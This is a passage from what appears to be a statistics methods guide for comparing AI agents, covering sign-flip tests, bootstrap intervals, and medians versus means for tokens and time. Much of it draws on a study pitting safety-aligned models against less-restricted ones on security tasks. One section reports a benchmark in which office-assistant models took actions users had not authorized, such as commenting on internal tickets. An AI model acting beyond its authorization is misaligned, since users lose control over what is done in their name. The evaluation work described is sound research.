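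### What the sign flips assume

Whether flipping signs is justified depends on the null hypothesis. One null hypothesis is that the two models are interchangeable on every task, so that swapping their names would not change the probability of any result. The test is then valid for any kind of score, provided the tasks are independent of each other. A weaker one is that the average gap over all tasks of this kind is zero. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that equal averages are not enough to make the test valid in that case. The gaps must also be symmetric around zero, so that a gap of +2 is as likely as one of −2.

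A skewed distribution of gaps can cause serious errors. Suppose the aligned model scores 0.2 points higher on 95% of tasks and the less-restricted model scores 3.8 points higher on the remaining 5%. The average gap is zero. A random sample of 30 tasks has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of including none of the rare ones. All 30 gaps then favour the aligned model, and p is about 0.000000002. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least 21% instead of the intended 5%.

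Milder skew distorts the false-alarm rate much less. If the less-restricted model scores 0.8 points higher on a fifth of tasks and 0.2 points lower on the rest, the false-alarm rate with 30 tasks is about 5.4%. Most of those false alarms favour the aligned model, which scores slightly higher on most tasks. If the true Gemma gaps have a similar shape, with the less-restricted model gaining a lot on a few tasks and losing a little elsewhere, the test is less likely than usual to wrongly favour that model. Researchers should publish the gap for each task so that readers can see whether a few tasks dominate.

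Symmetry matters less as the number of tasks grows. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) review the theory in *Randomization Inference*. Randomly flipping the signs of the task gaps produces mean gaps whose spread depends on the average squared gap. If the true average gap is zero, the average squared gap is also the variance of the gaps, so the flips reproduce the right amount of chance variation. With many independent tasks, the distribution of mean gaps from the flips and the real sampling distribution approach the same bell curve, even if the individual gaps are skewed. In large samples with normally distributed gaps, the test has the same power as the paired t-test.

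*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for voice agents in six languages. It averaged two attempts at each task for four model configurations, then used paired permutation tests to compare each language with English over 150 matched tasks. Task completion was 18.8 percentage points lower in Korean and 9.5 points lower in Mandarin, both with a corrected p-value reported as below 0.00005 rather than as a misleading zero. The differences for Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were not significant.

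More seeds might offer another way around the symmetry assumption. *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption* (Canay, Romano and Shaikh, 2017) proves that sign flips can be valid with only a few groups of observations if each group is large. This is because the average of many observations tends to vary symmetrically around its true value, even if single observations do not. The groups may differ in how much they vary, and observations within a group may depend on each other.

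But the proof requires every group to have the same true value, so here it covers the null hypothesis that the true gap is zero on every task. If the less-restricted model is better on some tasks and worse on others, running more seeds estimates those gaps more precisely but doesn't make a skewed distribution of gaps symmetric. Five seeds are also too few to rely on a result about large groups. The theorem therefore does little to support a claim about security tasks in general, and a larger sample of tasks would be more useful.

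The result does help with tasks that vary by different amounts. Canay and colleagues simulated sets of 8 and 16 groups, half with a different variance from the rest, and the sign-flip test kept its false-alarm rate at 5%. The t-test's rate could fall well below 5%, making it less able to detect small gaps. When all the groups had the same variance, the t-test was slightly more powerful.

Some researchers use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. It ranks the task gaps by size and flips the signs of the ranks, so a single very large gap has less influence. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages three seeds per task and applies this test to the differences. The Wilcoxon test also requires symmetry. It would not have changed the Gemma 26B success result, because when all six informative tasks favour the same model, the exact p-value is 2/64 whether the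 test uses gaps or ranks.

### A version for large samples

Durkalski and colleagues adapted McNemar's test to clustered data in 2003. Their statistic is a large-sample version of the task-blocked test. In *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* (2013), Melnikova, Wu and colleagues used it to check whether relatives could answer questions on behalf of people with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. In each of 33 pairs, a patient and a relative answered the same yes-or-no questions. Like five runs of the same task, answers from the same family are not independent.

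For task i, let bᵢ be the number of pairs in which only the less-restricted model succeeded, cᵢ the number in which only the aligned model did, and nᵢ the number of pairs. The task gap is dᵢ = (bᵢ − cᵢ)/nᵢ, and the statistic is

χ² = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)² / (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²).

Durkalski's statistic, χ², is the squared sum of the gaps divided by the variance that random sign flips would give that sum. Each flipped gap has mean zero and variance dᵢ², and the signs are independent, so the variance of the sum is d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ². When many tasks contribute and none dominates, the flipped sum is close to normal, and comparing χ² with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives nearly the same p-value as counting sign patterns. If every task has only one pair, the formula becomes (b − c)²/(b + c), the square of McNemar's asymptotic z.

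For the invented Gemma 26B split, with gaps measured in successes, χ² = 16² / (25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 256/56, or 4.57. Treating the 16 discordant pairs as independent would give 256/16, or 16, which is 3.5 times as large. This factor plays the same role as the design effect.

The approximation is much less reliable with only three or four informative tasks. All values in this table are calculated from published or invented counts.

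| Comparison | Informative units | χ² | Approximate p | Exact sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 26B success, invented split | 6 tasks | 4.57 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 31B success, standard coding | 3 tasks | 3.00 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Four equal gaps in one direction (invented) | 4 tasks | 4.00 | 0.046 | 0.125 |
| Smoking questions, parents and other relatives | 4 families | 3.57 | 0.059 | 0.125 |

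The third row would be significant under the approximation, but an exact test needs at least six informative tasks to reach significance. The last row comes from Melnikova and colleagues, who report five disagreements about smoking history among five families in this group, with a χ² of 3.57. These figures are possible only if four families had 2, 1, 1 and 1 disagreements, all in the same direction. The published p-value of 0.06 is borderline, but the exact test gives 0.125.

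The formula also roughly shows how much the Gemma 31B grounding gaps varied between tasks. A p-value of 0.0022 corresponds to a χ² of about 9.4. With 30 tasks and a mean gap of 0.64, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the aligned model would have matched or beaten the less-restricted one on grounding in about a quarter of the tasks.

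## How is a bootstrap interval built, and what should be resampled?

Researchers build a bootstrap interval by resampling their dataset many times and recording how much the gap between the two models changes. The unit they resample should match the claim. For a claim about tasks like those in the benchmark, the unit is a whole task with all its seeds, or a group of tasks if several share a design.

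### From resamples to an interval

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. For a gap in success rates over 30 tasks, it has five steps:

1. List the 30 task gaps.
2. Draw 30 tasks at random from the list, with replacement, so that the same task can come up more than once. A typical resample misses about 36% of the tasks and includes some others two or three times.
3. Average the gaps of the drawn tasks.
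4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually between 1,000 and 10,000.
5. Sort the resulting averages and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The researcher can't draw fresh sets of 30 tasks from the wider population, so the observed tasks stand in for it. The gaps calculated from bootstrap resamples centre on the observed gap, rather than on zero as with sign flips, and their spread shows how far the observed gap might be from the true one.

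Both models' results must come from the same draw of tasks. If a resample includes one task twice, it should include both models' runs on that task twice. Separate draws would compare the models on different sets of tasks, so the interval would include the differences in difficulty that pairing is supposed to cancel. In the earlier five-task grounding example, separate draws would make the interval almost four times as wide. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) applies each draw of questions to both models, all five wordings of every question and both conditions being compared.

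These steps give the percentile version. Another version, BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), uses the same resamples but reads the ends of the interval at adjusted percentiles, to allow for skew. It needs two numbers. The bias correction, z₀, depends on the share of resampled gaps that fall below the observed one, and it is zero if that share is half. The acceleration, a, measures how quickly the spread of the estimate changes as the true gap changes, and the researcher estimates it by leaving out one task at a time. The adjusted percentiles are

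Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))),

with z = −1.96 for the lower end and z = 1.96 for the upper. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve below x. If both corrections are zero, the formula gives 2.5% and 97.5%, and the two versions agree. They differ when a few large gaps stretch the resampled averages in one direction, as in the Gemma 26B success data. Chandrahas's library offers both.

### Runs, tasks or seeds

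The less-restricted Gemma 26B led its aligned counterpart by 10.7 points. A normal approximation, which takes 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, gives 10.7 ± 4.9 points if the units are the 150 pairs of runs. If the units are tasks, it gives 10.7 ± 9.2 points for the invented split of the 16 successes over six tasks, and a margin between 7.9 and 9.7 points for any other split over six tasks. All the intervals below are calculated from the published totals and the invented split.

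| Unit resampled | Version | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 pairs of runs | normal approximation | 5.7 to 15.6 |
| 150 pairs of runs | percentile | 6.0 to 16.0 |
| 30 tasks | normal approximation | 1.5 to 19.8 |
| 30 tasks | percentile | 2.7 to 20.7 |
| 30 tasks | BCa | 4.0 to 23.3 |

The choice of resampling unit matters much more here than the choice between percentile and BCa intervals. Resampling runs suggests that the advantage is at least 6 points, while resampling tasks allows for an advantage of less than 3. BCa moves both ends of the interval upwards, using the 5.7th and 99.3rd percentiles of the resampled averages, because the few tasks with many successes skew those averages to the right. David and Gervais don't say which unit they resampled for their bootstrap intervals.

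For a claim about these 30 tasks alone, the researcher keeps every task and resamples only the seeds within each. With the invented split, this gives roughly 10.7 ± 2.9 points. Only the five tasks with mixed results contribute to that margin, because resampling a task with five successes or five failures always gives the same average. Resampling runs gives a margin that is too wide for a claim about these 30 tasks and too narrow for a claim about tasks of this kind.

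Two-level resampling, which draws tasks and then draws five seeds from each drawn task, counts most of the variation between seeds twice. A task solved with three seeds out of five might have been solved with two or four in another experiment, so the task averages already include this variation. Drawing tasks alone therefore reproduces it, and drawing seeds as well adds most of it again.

In the Gemma 26B example, the second level raises the margin from 9.0 to 9.4 points. (The 9.0 is below the 9.2 above because the bootstrap divides the squared deviations by 30, while the usual formula divides by 29.) Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few tasks, and the extra width partly offsets this, but only by accident. A researcher who wants to generalise to new tasks can resample only the tasks and keep each task's seeds together.

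### Units larger than a task

Tasks can be near-copies of one another. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models as office assistants on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted how often each model took an action the user had not authorized. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, and four models also added a comment to an internal ticket. The 201 tasks came from 47 templates, each used to make four or five tasks with different names and wording but the same trap. A model that falls into the trap in one version will probably do so in the others, so the study resampled the 47 templates 10,000 times, using the same templates for both models in each comparison.

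DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks, 87.6% and 88.1%, but DeepSeek took unauthorized actions 16.4 points more often, with an interval from 8.9 to 24.8. As a check, the study ran McNemar's exact test on the individual tasks, and the difference remained significant after Holm's correction for all 55 pairs of models.

Resampling templates matters more for another result. Unauthorized actions were 30.3 points more common on ambiguous requests than on the rest, with an interval from 9.7 to 53.1. Treating all 2,211 runs as independent would give a margin of about 4.5 points either side (calculated from the published counts). The reported interval is almost five times as wide, largely because the ambiguous requests come from only 11 templates.

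Each model attempted each task once, at temperature 0. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore describes its intervals as covering the choice of templates but not the variation between repeated runs. The intervals probably cover both, because any random variation in the single runs is already part of the template averages being resampled. A second level of resampling is unnecessary for the same reason. With one run per task, the design cannot show how much of the intervals' width comes from this random variation.

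Resampling larger units sometimes has little effect on the results. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, up to nine questions were about the same graph and up to four about the same table. Resampling whole graphs and tables instead of individual questions changed a few results but reversed none.

### When a model never succeeds

The aligned Gemma 26B failed all 150 runs. Every resample therefore contains only failures, and the bootstrap interval for the model's success rate is a single point, 0%. Using BCa doesn't fix this, because its acceleration would be zero divided by zero.

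An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids the problem by working from possible true rates. If the true success rate is θ, the probability of N failures in N independent runs is (1 − θ)ᴺ. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 0.025:

θ = 1 − 0.025^(1/N).

For 150 independent runs, the limit is 2.4%. But if all five seeds of a task always gave the same result, the runs would provide only as much information as 30 independent runs, and the limit would be 11.6%. With clustering between these extremes, a reasonable limit would be between 2.4% and 11.6%.

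The same flaw affects the interval for the gap. In every resample behind the Gemma 26B table, the aligned model's success rate is exactly zero, so all the interval's width comes from the less-restricted model. On the six proof-of-trigger tasks, where both Gemma 26B models failed every run, the bootstrap interval for the gap runs from zero to zero, as if the models were known to be equally good. Yet if each task counts as one trial, the exact upper limit for either model's success rate is 46%.

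### Intervals from small benchmarks

A bootstrap interval can be too narrow even when its width is above zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this with simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation when there are many independent results. For each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 or 100 questions), they generated 200 datasets from each of 100 true success rates. They measured coverage, the proportion of intervals that contained the true value.

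With 100 questions, 95% normal-approximation intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals based on 10,000 resamples also fell well short of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures when questions came in clusters and when two models answered the same questions. On a real benchmark of 15 mathematics competition problems, both the normal and the bootstrap intervals shrank to a single point for some models.

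Small coverage failures are easy to miss. Chandrahas checked the library's bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated datasets. An interval with 92.5% coverage would contain the true value in about 185 of them, compared with about 190 for one with the intended 95% coverage. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

One cause of low coverage is that a small sample can miss rare successes. If a model solves 5% of tasks with every seed and never solves the rest, a random sample of 30 tasks has a 21% chance of including none that it can solve, as in the earlier example of skewed gaps. The bootstrap interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate of 5%, so coverage can't exceed 79% however many resamples the researcher draws.

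Bowyer and colleagues recommend different methods for different designs:

- For one model and independent questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. With no successes, the Wilson upper limit is 2.5% for 150 runs and 11.4% for 30. They consider the exact binomial interval too wide in practice.
- For one model and clustered questions, they recommend a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. A further parameter, estimated from the data, controls how much those rates vary.
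- For two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that uses the same four counts as McNemar's table. It draws 10,000 candidate combinations of the two success rates and the correlation between the models' results, then weights each by how well it predicts the four counts. The interval comes from the weighted differences between the two rates.

Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations favour the Bayesian methods because the true rates were drawn from the same distributions that those methods assume, which guarantees correct coverage on average if the calculations are accurate. They also tried other distributions, including one centred near 17%, not far above the success rates of the agents here. For a single model on independent questions, the Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but their coverage still generally matched or exceeded that of the normal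 approximation.

None of these methods fits David and Gervais's data exactly. The paired method assumes independent questions, and the clustered one handles only one model at a time. A researcher would need to combine them to account for both pairing and repeated seeds. Resampling tasks is much simpler and at least uses the right unit, but its interval limits are approximate with 30 tasks and poor with eight.

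### When the interval and the p-value disagree

When the interval and the test both use the same normal approximation, a 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the test is significant at 0.05. A percentile interval and a sign-permutation test can disagree. In the reconstructed results for the standard coding suite, the less-restricted Gemma 31B solved three of eight tasks with every seed, while the aligned model solved none. A resample of the tasks shows no gap only if it misses all three, which happens with probability (5/8)⁸, or 2.3%. This is just under 2.5%, so the percentile interval of 12.5 to 75 points excludes zero, but the task-blocked test gives p = 0.25.

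With 10,000 random resamples, the lower limit would instead be zero in roughly one analysis in eight, only because of which resamples the program drew. Chandrahas's library prints a bootstrap interval beside the p-value of every paired test, so a user could see this contradiction in a single line of output.

The two methods differ partly in how much chance variation they allow. Let dᵢ be the gap on task i and d̄ the mean gap over the n tasks. The variance of the mean gap is Σdᵢ²/n² under sign flips and Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²/n² under resampling, which is smaller by d̄²/n. In the coding example, the standard errors are 21.7 points for sign flips and 17.1 for resampling. With three informative tasks, the sign-flip p-value also cannot fall below 0.25, a limit the bootstrap does not have.

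With so few informative tasks, the exact test is the better guide to whether chance could explain the gap, but the interval still gives a rough idea of the gap's size. A researcher who needs the test and the interval to agree can build the interval from the test. To do this, the researcher subtracts each possible value of the true gap from every task gap, repeats the sign-flip test, and keeps the values that the test does not reject. This method requires the task gaps to be symmetric around the true gap, which is doubtful when most are zero and a few are large.

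Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results show that the disagreement can go in either direction. They measured how much the accuracy gap between two models changes when the questions are reworded, taking the largest gap across five wordings minus the smallest. They then asked whether this spread was wider when the models had tools than when they answered directly. For questions about molecules, they made 60 comparisons, using 15 pairs of models and four ways of writing each molecule. They tested these comparisons with a bootstrap over questions and with an exchange test, which randomly swaps the results of the two conditions within each question.

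| | Bootstrap | Exchange test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools significantly widened the spread | 34 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Tools significantly narrowed the spread | 2 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| False alarms in simulated data at the 0.05 level | 12% of 600 | 6.7% of 180 |

The first two rows are counts after Holm's correction, while the false-alarm rates are for single comparisons before correction. The bootstrap gave more false alarms in simulation but found fewer significant differences in the real data. The extra false alarms may come from the measure itself. Random noise tends to push the largest and smallest gaps further apart, so resampled spreads are usually too wide, and the error may differ between the two conditions.

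The simulations may also be of little use for judging the real comparisons, because they used two conditions with equal accuracy, whereas tools raised accuracy on the molecule questions by 23 to 56 percentage points. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore treat the counts of significant results as exploratory. They base their conclusions about size on the measured differences in spread and on further experiments that changed how the models used the tools.

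## Why report medians for tokens, tool calls and time, and when is the mean needed?

The median is the middle value when runs are sorted by tokens, tool calls or time. It describes a typical run and barely changes if a few runs become very long. The mean takes every run's full usage into account, so it is needed for totals. The median and mean can rank models differently, because a few of an agent's runs are often much longer than the rest.

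David and Gervais planned to report medians, but their paper has no table of tokens, tool calls or time. Those figures are in the analysis folders of the published data, and the worked examples here use invented numbers instead.

### Why a few runs cost so much

An agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far with every call, so the model reads the early text again and again. If each step adds a tokens to the conversation, step k reads about k × a tokens, and a run of n steps reads

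a + 2a + … + na = a × n(n + 1)/2.

If each step adds 500 tokens, the model reads 27,500 tokens in a 10-step run and 105,000 in a 20-step run, so doubling the steps almost quadruples the tokens. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the effect on price but not on the token count.

Loops and retries are a common source of extra steps. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and ranked the four runs by cost. The expensive runs repeated views and edits of the same files much more often. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off.

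Researchers should report time and tokens separately, because a run lengthened by a loop can still generate fewer tokens. When Aggarwal and colleagues set Gemini 3 Flash Preview to low reasoning effort, it repeated actions that had already failed, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations. It averaged 56.0 steps and 492 seconds per task, against 32.5 steps and 268 seconds at medium effort, but generated fewer tokens (1,598 against 4,125).

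### How uneven the costs are

In Bai and colleagues' data, the highest token count among four runs on the same problem was about twice the lowest on average, and 30 times the lowest in the most extreme cases. Token use also varied greatly between problems, and the highest problem average was about 7 million tokens above the lowest.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, found similar variation in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Among ten runs of the same task on the same code, the run that read the most tokens typically read about 2.5 times as many as the run that read the fewest. On one task, the ten runs ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million tokens.

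Time can be far more uneven. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops, but in early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, at least 60 times the median. *TraceLab* (2026) measured single tool calls by coding agents. For Claude, 70% of calls finished in under a second and together took less than 1% of all tool time, while the 4.9% that lasted over a minute took 92%. Some of the slow tools ask the user a question, so part of that time was probably spent waiting for a person.

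*SkillGym* (2026) found a milder skew in its saved runs, where the longest 10% contained between 19.7% and 23.9% of the tokens. Those runs were all successful, and the count covers the saved text, which presumably includes each message once even if the model read it several times. Both choices would make token use look more even.

### When the median and the mean disagree

Suppose the two models attempt five tasks, with these costs in thousands of tokens.

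| Task | Aligned | Less-restricted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| R | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| S | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| T | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Median | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Mean | 16.4 | 9.2 | −7.2 |

The less-restricted model uses more tokens than the aligned model on four tasks out of five, and its median is higher. But it uses only 46,000 tokens in total, against the aligned model's 82,000, so its mean is much lower. A researcher who published only the medians would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about which model uses more tokens from one who published only the means.

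The saving comes entirely from task T. Without it, the mean difference would be +1. A sign-permutation test on the five differences gives a p-value of 1. The differences sum to −36, and no combination of signs brings the sum closer to zero, because the other four tasks can offset at most 4 of the 40. The aligned model used more tokens in total on these five tasks, but this gives no reason to expect the same on five new ones.

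The pooled and median results disagree less in real data from Trivedi and Schmitt. They built pairs of code repositories that behave alike but differ in how cleanly the code is written, then ran Claude Code ten times per task on each version. Over all 33 tasks, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens on the cleaner code. On the 27 tasks designed to expose the difference, the median change was −4.5%, with changes ranging from −47% to +44%. The agent read fewer tokens on the cleaner version in 16 of these tasks and more in 11. If the two outcomes were equally likely on each task, a split at least that uneven would occur 44% of the time. The pooled reduction may be real, but it is weak evidence about what would happen on the next task.

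Before averaging, Trivedi and Schmitt also discarded every run more than 50% above or below the median of its ten repetitions, which removed 9.7% of the runs. This kind of filter makes the averages steadier, but they no longer measure the actual bill, which includes the discarded runs. If the five costs in the table had come from five runs of a single task, the filter would have dropped the 60 and the 20, leaving means of 5.5 for the aligned model and 6.5 for the less-restricted one. The less-restricted model would then have appeared more expensive instead of cheaper.

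### The median difference and the difference of medians

The mean of the paired differences always equals the difference between the two means, but the median of the paired differences need not equal the difference between the two medians. Suppose the aligned model uses 1, 2 and 9 thousand tokens on three tasks, and the less-restricted model uses 2, 9 and 1. Both medians are 2, so the difference between them is zero. The paired differences (less-restricted minus aligned) are +1, +7 and −8, so their median is +1. The two summaries can also have opposite signs. If the aligned model uses 1, 5 and 9 thousand tokens and the less-restricted model uses 2, 10 and 3, the difference between the medians is −2, but the median paired difference is +1.

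A paired comparison should use the median of the differences, because it describes how much more one model typically uses than the other on the same task. The difference between the two models' medians compares middle runs that may come from different tasks, so differences in task difficulty don't cancel out.

With several seeds per task, though, it is safer to summarise each model's seeds within a task first, subtract one summary from the other, and take the median of the 30 task differences. A researcher should not take the median over individual pairs of runs, because it can depend on how the seeds are matched. If the values 1, 2, 9 and 2, 9, 1 came from three seeds of one task, both models would have produced the same three values, and the median difference of +1 would come only from the arbitrary matching.

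A ratio of medians is not a paired summary, even when the bootstrap resamples tasks in pairs. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) compared software agents that delete parts of their history with agents that keep it all. Run lengths and costs had long tails, so the paper reported the ratio of medians over 100 tasks. Its bootstrap drew the same tasks for both agents in each of 10,000 resamples. This gives a suitable interval for the ratio of medians, but that ratio does not measure how much the cost changes on a typical task.

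### Whoever pays needs the mean

For decades, health economists have argued against using medians for costs. Thompson and Barber (2000), in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?*, point out that a health service planning its budget needs the total cost of treating all patients, and the mean is the only average that gives this total when multiplied by the number of patients. The *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* likewise describes the mean as the figure policy makers need, even though healthcare costs are skewed and often heavy-tailed.

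In one of Thompson and Barber's examples, women with heavy menstrual bleeding had either a hysterectomy or a smaller operation to remove the lining of the womb. The smaller operation had a median cost of £523, but complications and further surgery in a few patients raised the mean to £790. The hysterectomy had a median cost of £1,053 and a mean of £1,110. The smaller operation was therefore £530 cheaper by the median but £320 cheaper by the mean, so a planner who multiplied the median difference by the number of patients would overstate the total saving by about two thirds.

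Choosing a test because the data are skewed can change the question in the same way. In a trial of exercise classes for back pain, the mean costs were £360 with the classes and £508 with usual care. A t-test on the means gave a p-value of 0.32, while the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the two distributions by rank, gave 0.02. Thompson and Barber call the second result "extremely misleading" as evidence about cost. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can mislead in the same way for paired runs. In the five-task example, its ranks point to lower use by the aligned model, although that model's total is nearly twice as large.

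The argument applies to anyone who pays for agents. At the mean token counts in that example, 10,000 runs would use 164 million tokens with the aligned model and 92 million with the less-restricted one. Multiplying the medians by 10,000 instead would give 60 million and 70 million, which underestimates both totals and wrongly puts the less-restricted model higher.

The median better suits the different question of how altered safety training changes an agent's ordinary behaviour. David and Gervais ran their models locally, so no provider charged them by the token, and their closest equivalent expense would be machine time. The median is also less sensitive to a single extreme run, though this matters less when an agent is consistent. In five passes through the same 50 desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low effort took a mean of 89.5 seconds per task, with a spread of only about 2 seconds between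 passes.

If the aligned model gets stuck in a loop on one task in five, the median will hide this, even though it may be the most important difference in behaviour between the two models. Researchers should therefore report both the mean and the median, with a high percentile or the largest value to show the tail. *Has increased clinical experience with methotrexate reduced the direct costs*, a study of treatments for ectopic pregnancy, reported the mean, standard deviation, median and range for each group, with a bootstrap interval for the difference in cost. As with the choice of test, researchers should decide in advance which summary answers their main question.

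### Ratios and logarithms

A difference of 1,000 tokens is large on a task that normally takes 4,000 and trivial on one that takes 60,000. Ratios put tasks of different sizes on the same scale. For each task, a researcher divides the less-restricted model's tokens, tool calls or time by the aligned model's, then takes the median or geometric mean of the ratios. To get the geometric mean, the researcher averages the logarithms of the ratios and exponentiates the result. In the five-task example, the ratios are 1.25, 1.20, 1.17, 1.14 and 0.33.

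| Summary | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 1.17 | a typical task costs 17% more |
| Geometric mean ratio | 0.92 | the average proportional change is a fall of 8% |
| Ratio of means | 0.56 | the total bill is 44% smaller |

The geometric mean gives every task's proportional change equal weight, so a task with very high usage still affects it but no longer dominates. It summarises efficiency reasonably well but does not replace the ratio of means. Thompson and Barber criticise studies that print ordinary means next to a p-value calculated from logarithms, since readers will assume the test compared the means. Ratios also fail when a count is zero, as when an agent submits its report without making any tool calls, so the plain difference is usually better for tool calls.

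### Budgets, failures and successes

Token counts, tool calls and times recorded under a budget, such as David and Gervais's limits on time and model calls, depend partly on that budget. If a limit had stopped every run in the five-task example at 20,000 tokens, the aligned model would have used 20,000 tokens on task T instead of 60,000, and its mean would have fallen from 16,400 to 8,400. The less-restricted model, with a mean of 9,200, would then have had the higher mean as well as the higher median. The medians would not have changed, so they are a good choice when only a few runs hit the limit. If more than half of a model's runs hit it, however, the median equals the limit. The truncated figures are the right ones for someone who will use the agent with the same limit, since steps the agent never takes use no tokens or time. In any other case, the report needs to state how many of each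 model's runs were cut off.

A model can also use few tokens because it stops early, for example after one malformed command. The less-restricted Llama's many tool failures could have lowered its token use in this way, or raised it if the model kept retrying. Failed attempts often use more tokens than successful ones. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an earlier study, SWE-Effi, in which failed attempts used four times the resources of successful ones on average. Lower resource use is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each model succeeded.

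Counting only successful runs doesn't solve this, because the models may have succeeded on different tasks. Suppose both models solve two easy tasks using 5,000 tokens each, and only the less-restricted model also solves two hard ones, using 25,000 each. It then averages 15,000 tokens per successful run against the other model's 5,000, although both used the same number on the tasks they both solved. Bai and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing models on the 230 problems that all of them solved, where the models ranked in much the same order as on the problems that all of them failed. David and Gervais's data are too sparse for this approach, because the reconstructed tables contain only one pair of runs in which both models succeeded.

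Resource use per success, the total tokens, tool calls or time divided by the number of successes, includes the failed runs and has an obvious practical meaning. It is undefined for the aligned Gemma 26B and the less-restricted Llama, which never succeeded. For the aligned Gemma 31B, with one success in 150 runs, it equals the total for all 150 runs, and a second success with the same total would have halved it. A bootstrap over tasks doesn't solve the problem, because 36% of the resamples would miss the one task with a success, leaving the ratio undefined. Successes per million tokens would be zero instead of undefined when there are no successes. With so few successes, though, reporting the success rate and the resource use per run side by side is clearer.

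### Why intervals for median counts move in steps

Tool calls are whole numbers, so the median of a resample can take only a few values. Suppose two models each attempt 30 tasks. They make the same number of tool calls on 9 tasks, and the less-restricted model makes one more on 16 and two more on 5. The median difference is one call. The median of a resample falls below one only if at least 15 of the 30 draws come from the 9 tied tasks, which happens 1.7% of the time. The 95% percentile interval therefore runs from 1 to 1, as if the typical difference were known exactly.

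Small changes in the data then cause sudden jumps.

| Tasks with no difference | Tasks with +1 | Tasks with +2 | Median difference | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 11 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

Changing two tasks by one call each moves the lower end of the interval from 1 to 0, so the interval no longer excludes zero. More resamples don't help, because the interval moves in steps when the data are whole numbers of calls. Averaging the five seeds within each task would make the steps smaller, since differences could then be fifths of a call. Token counts and times have many more possible values, so their intervals are usually smoother, though an end can still jump if there is a wide gap between neighbouring values near the median. For tool calls, a small table of how many tasks had each difference is often more informative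 than the interval.

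## When does a significant gap show an effect of alignment?

A significant gap shows that two models perform differently, but it doesn't show why. To attribute the gap to safety training, a researcher also has to find the pattern that such training would produce and rule out other causes. David and Gervais set four conditions for claiming that alignment affects security work specifically, and none of their four model pairs meets all of them.

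### The four conditions

1. The less-restricted model succeeds more often in the paired comparison.
2. The aligned model refuses more often, fully or partly, or holds back more actions, or its traces show that it omits more security-specific steps.
3. The aligned model falls behind at steps the security work requires, and not only through poor planning, malformed commands or misuse of tools.
4. The less-restricted model has no comparable advantage on ordinary coding tasks.

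Only the two Gemma pairs meet condition 1. Condition 2 is doubtful for Gemma 31B, because its traces contain no refusals or suppressed actions. The aligned model names the vulnerable function less often, which might count as an omission, but finding the faulty function is part of any debugging.

Condition 3 depends on the failure labels, which give one main cause for each failed run, and those labels are not very reliable. The two language-model reviewers who graded 120 Gemma runs also labelled the failures, without seeing the original labels. They chose the same label as the original in only 37% and 47% of cases. Cohen's kappa adjusts such figures for agreement by chance:

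κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between the original labels and each reviewer's labels, it was 0.25 for one reviewer and 0.37 for the other. The reviewers agreed better with each other, on 73% of labels (κ = 0.62), so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the original labels. They agreed 93% of the time on whether a run had succeeded (κ = 0.87).

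The labels are least reliable on the hardest tasks. For 34 runs that failed at the validation stage, the reviewers agreed on the type of failure only 35% of the time (κ = 0.21). One reviewer attributed 12 of these failures to ungrounded claims, while the other attributed none to them. The study's main text reports 0.35 as the kappa, but its table lists that figure as raw agreement.

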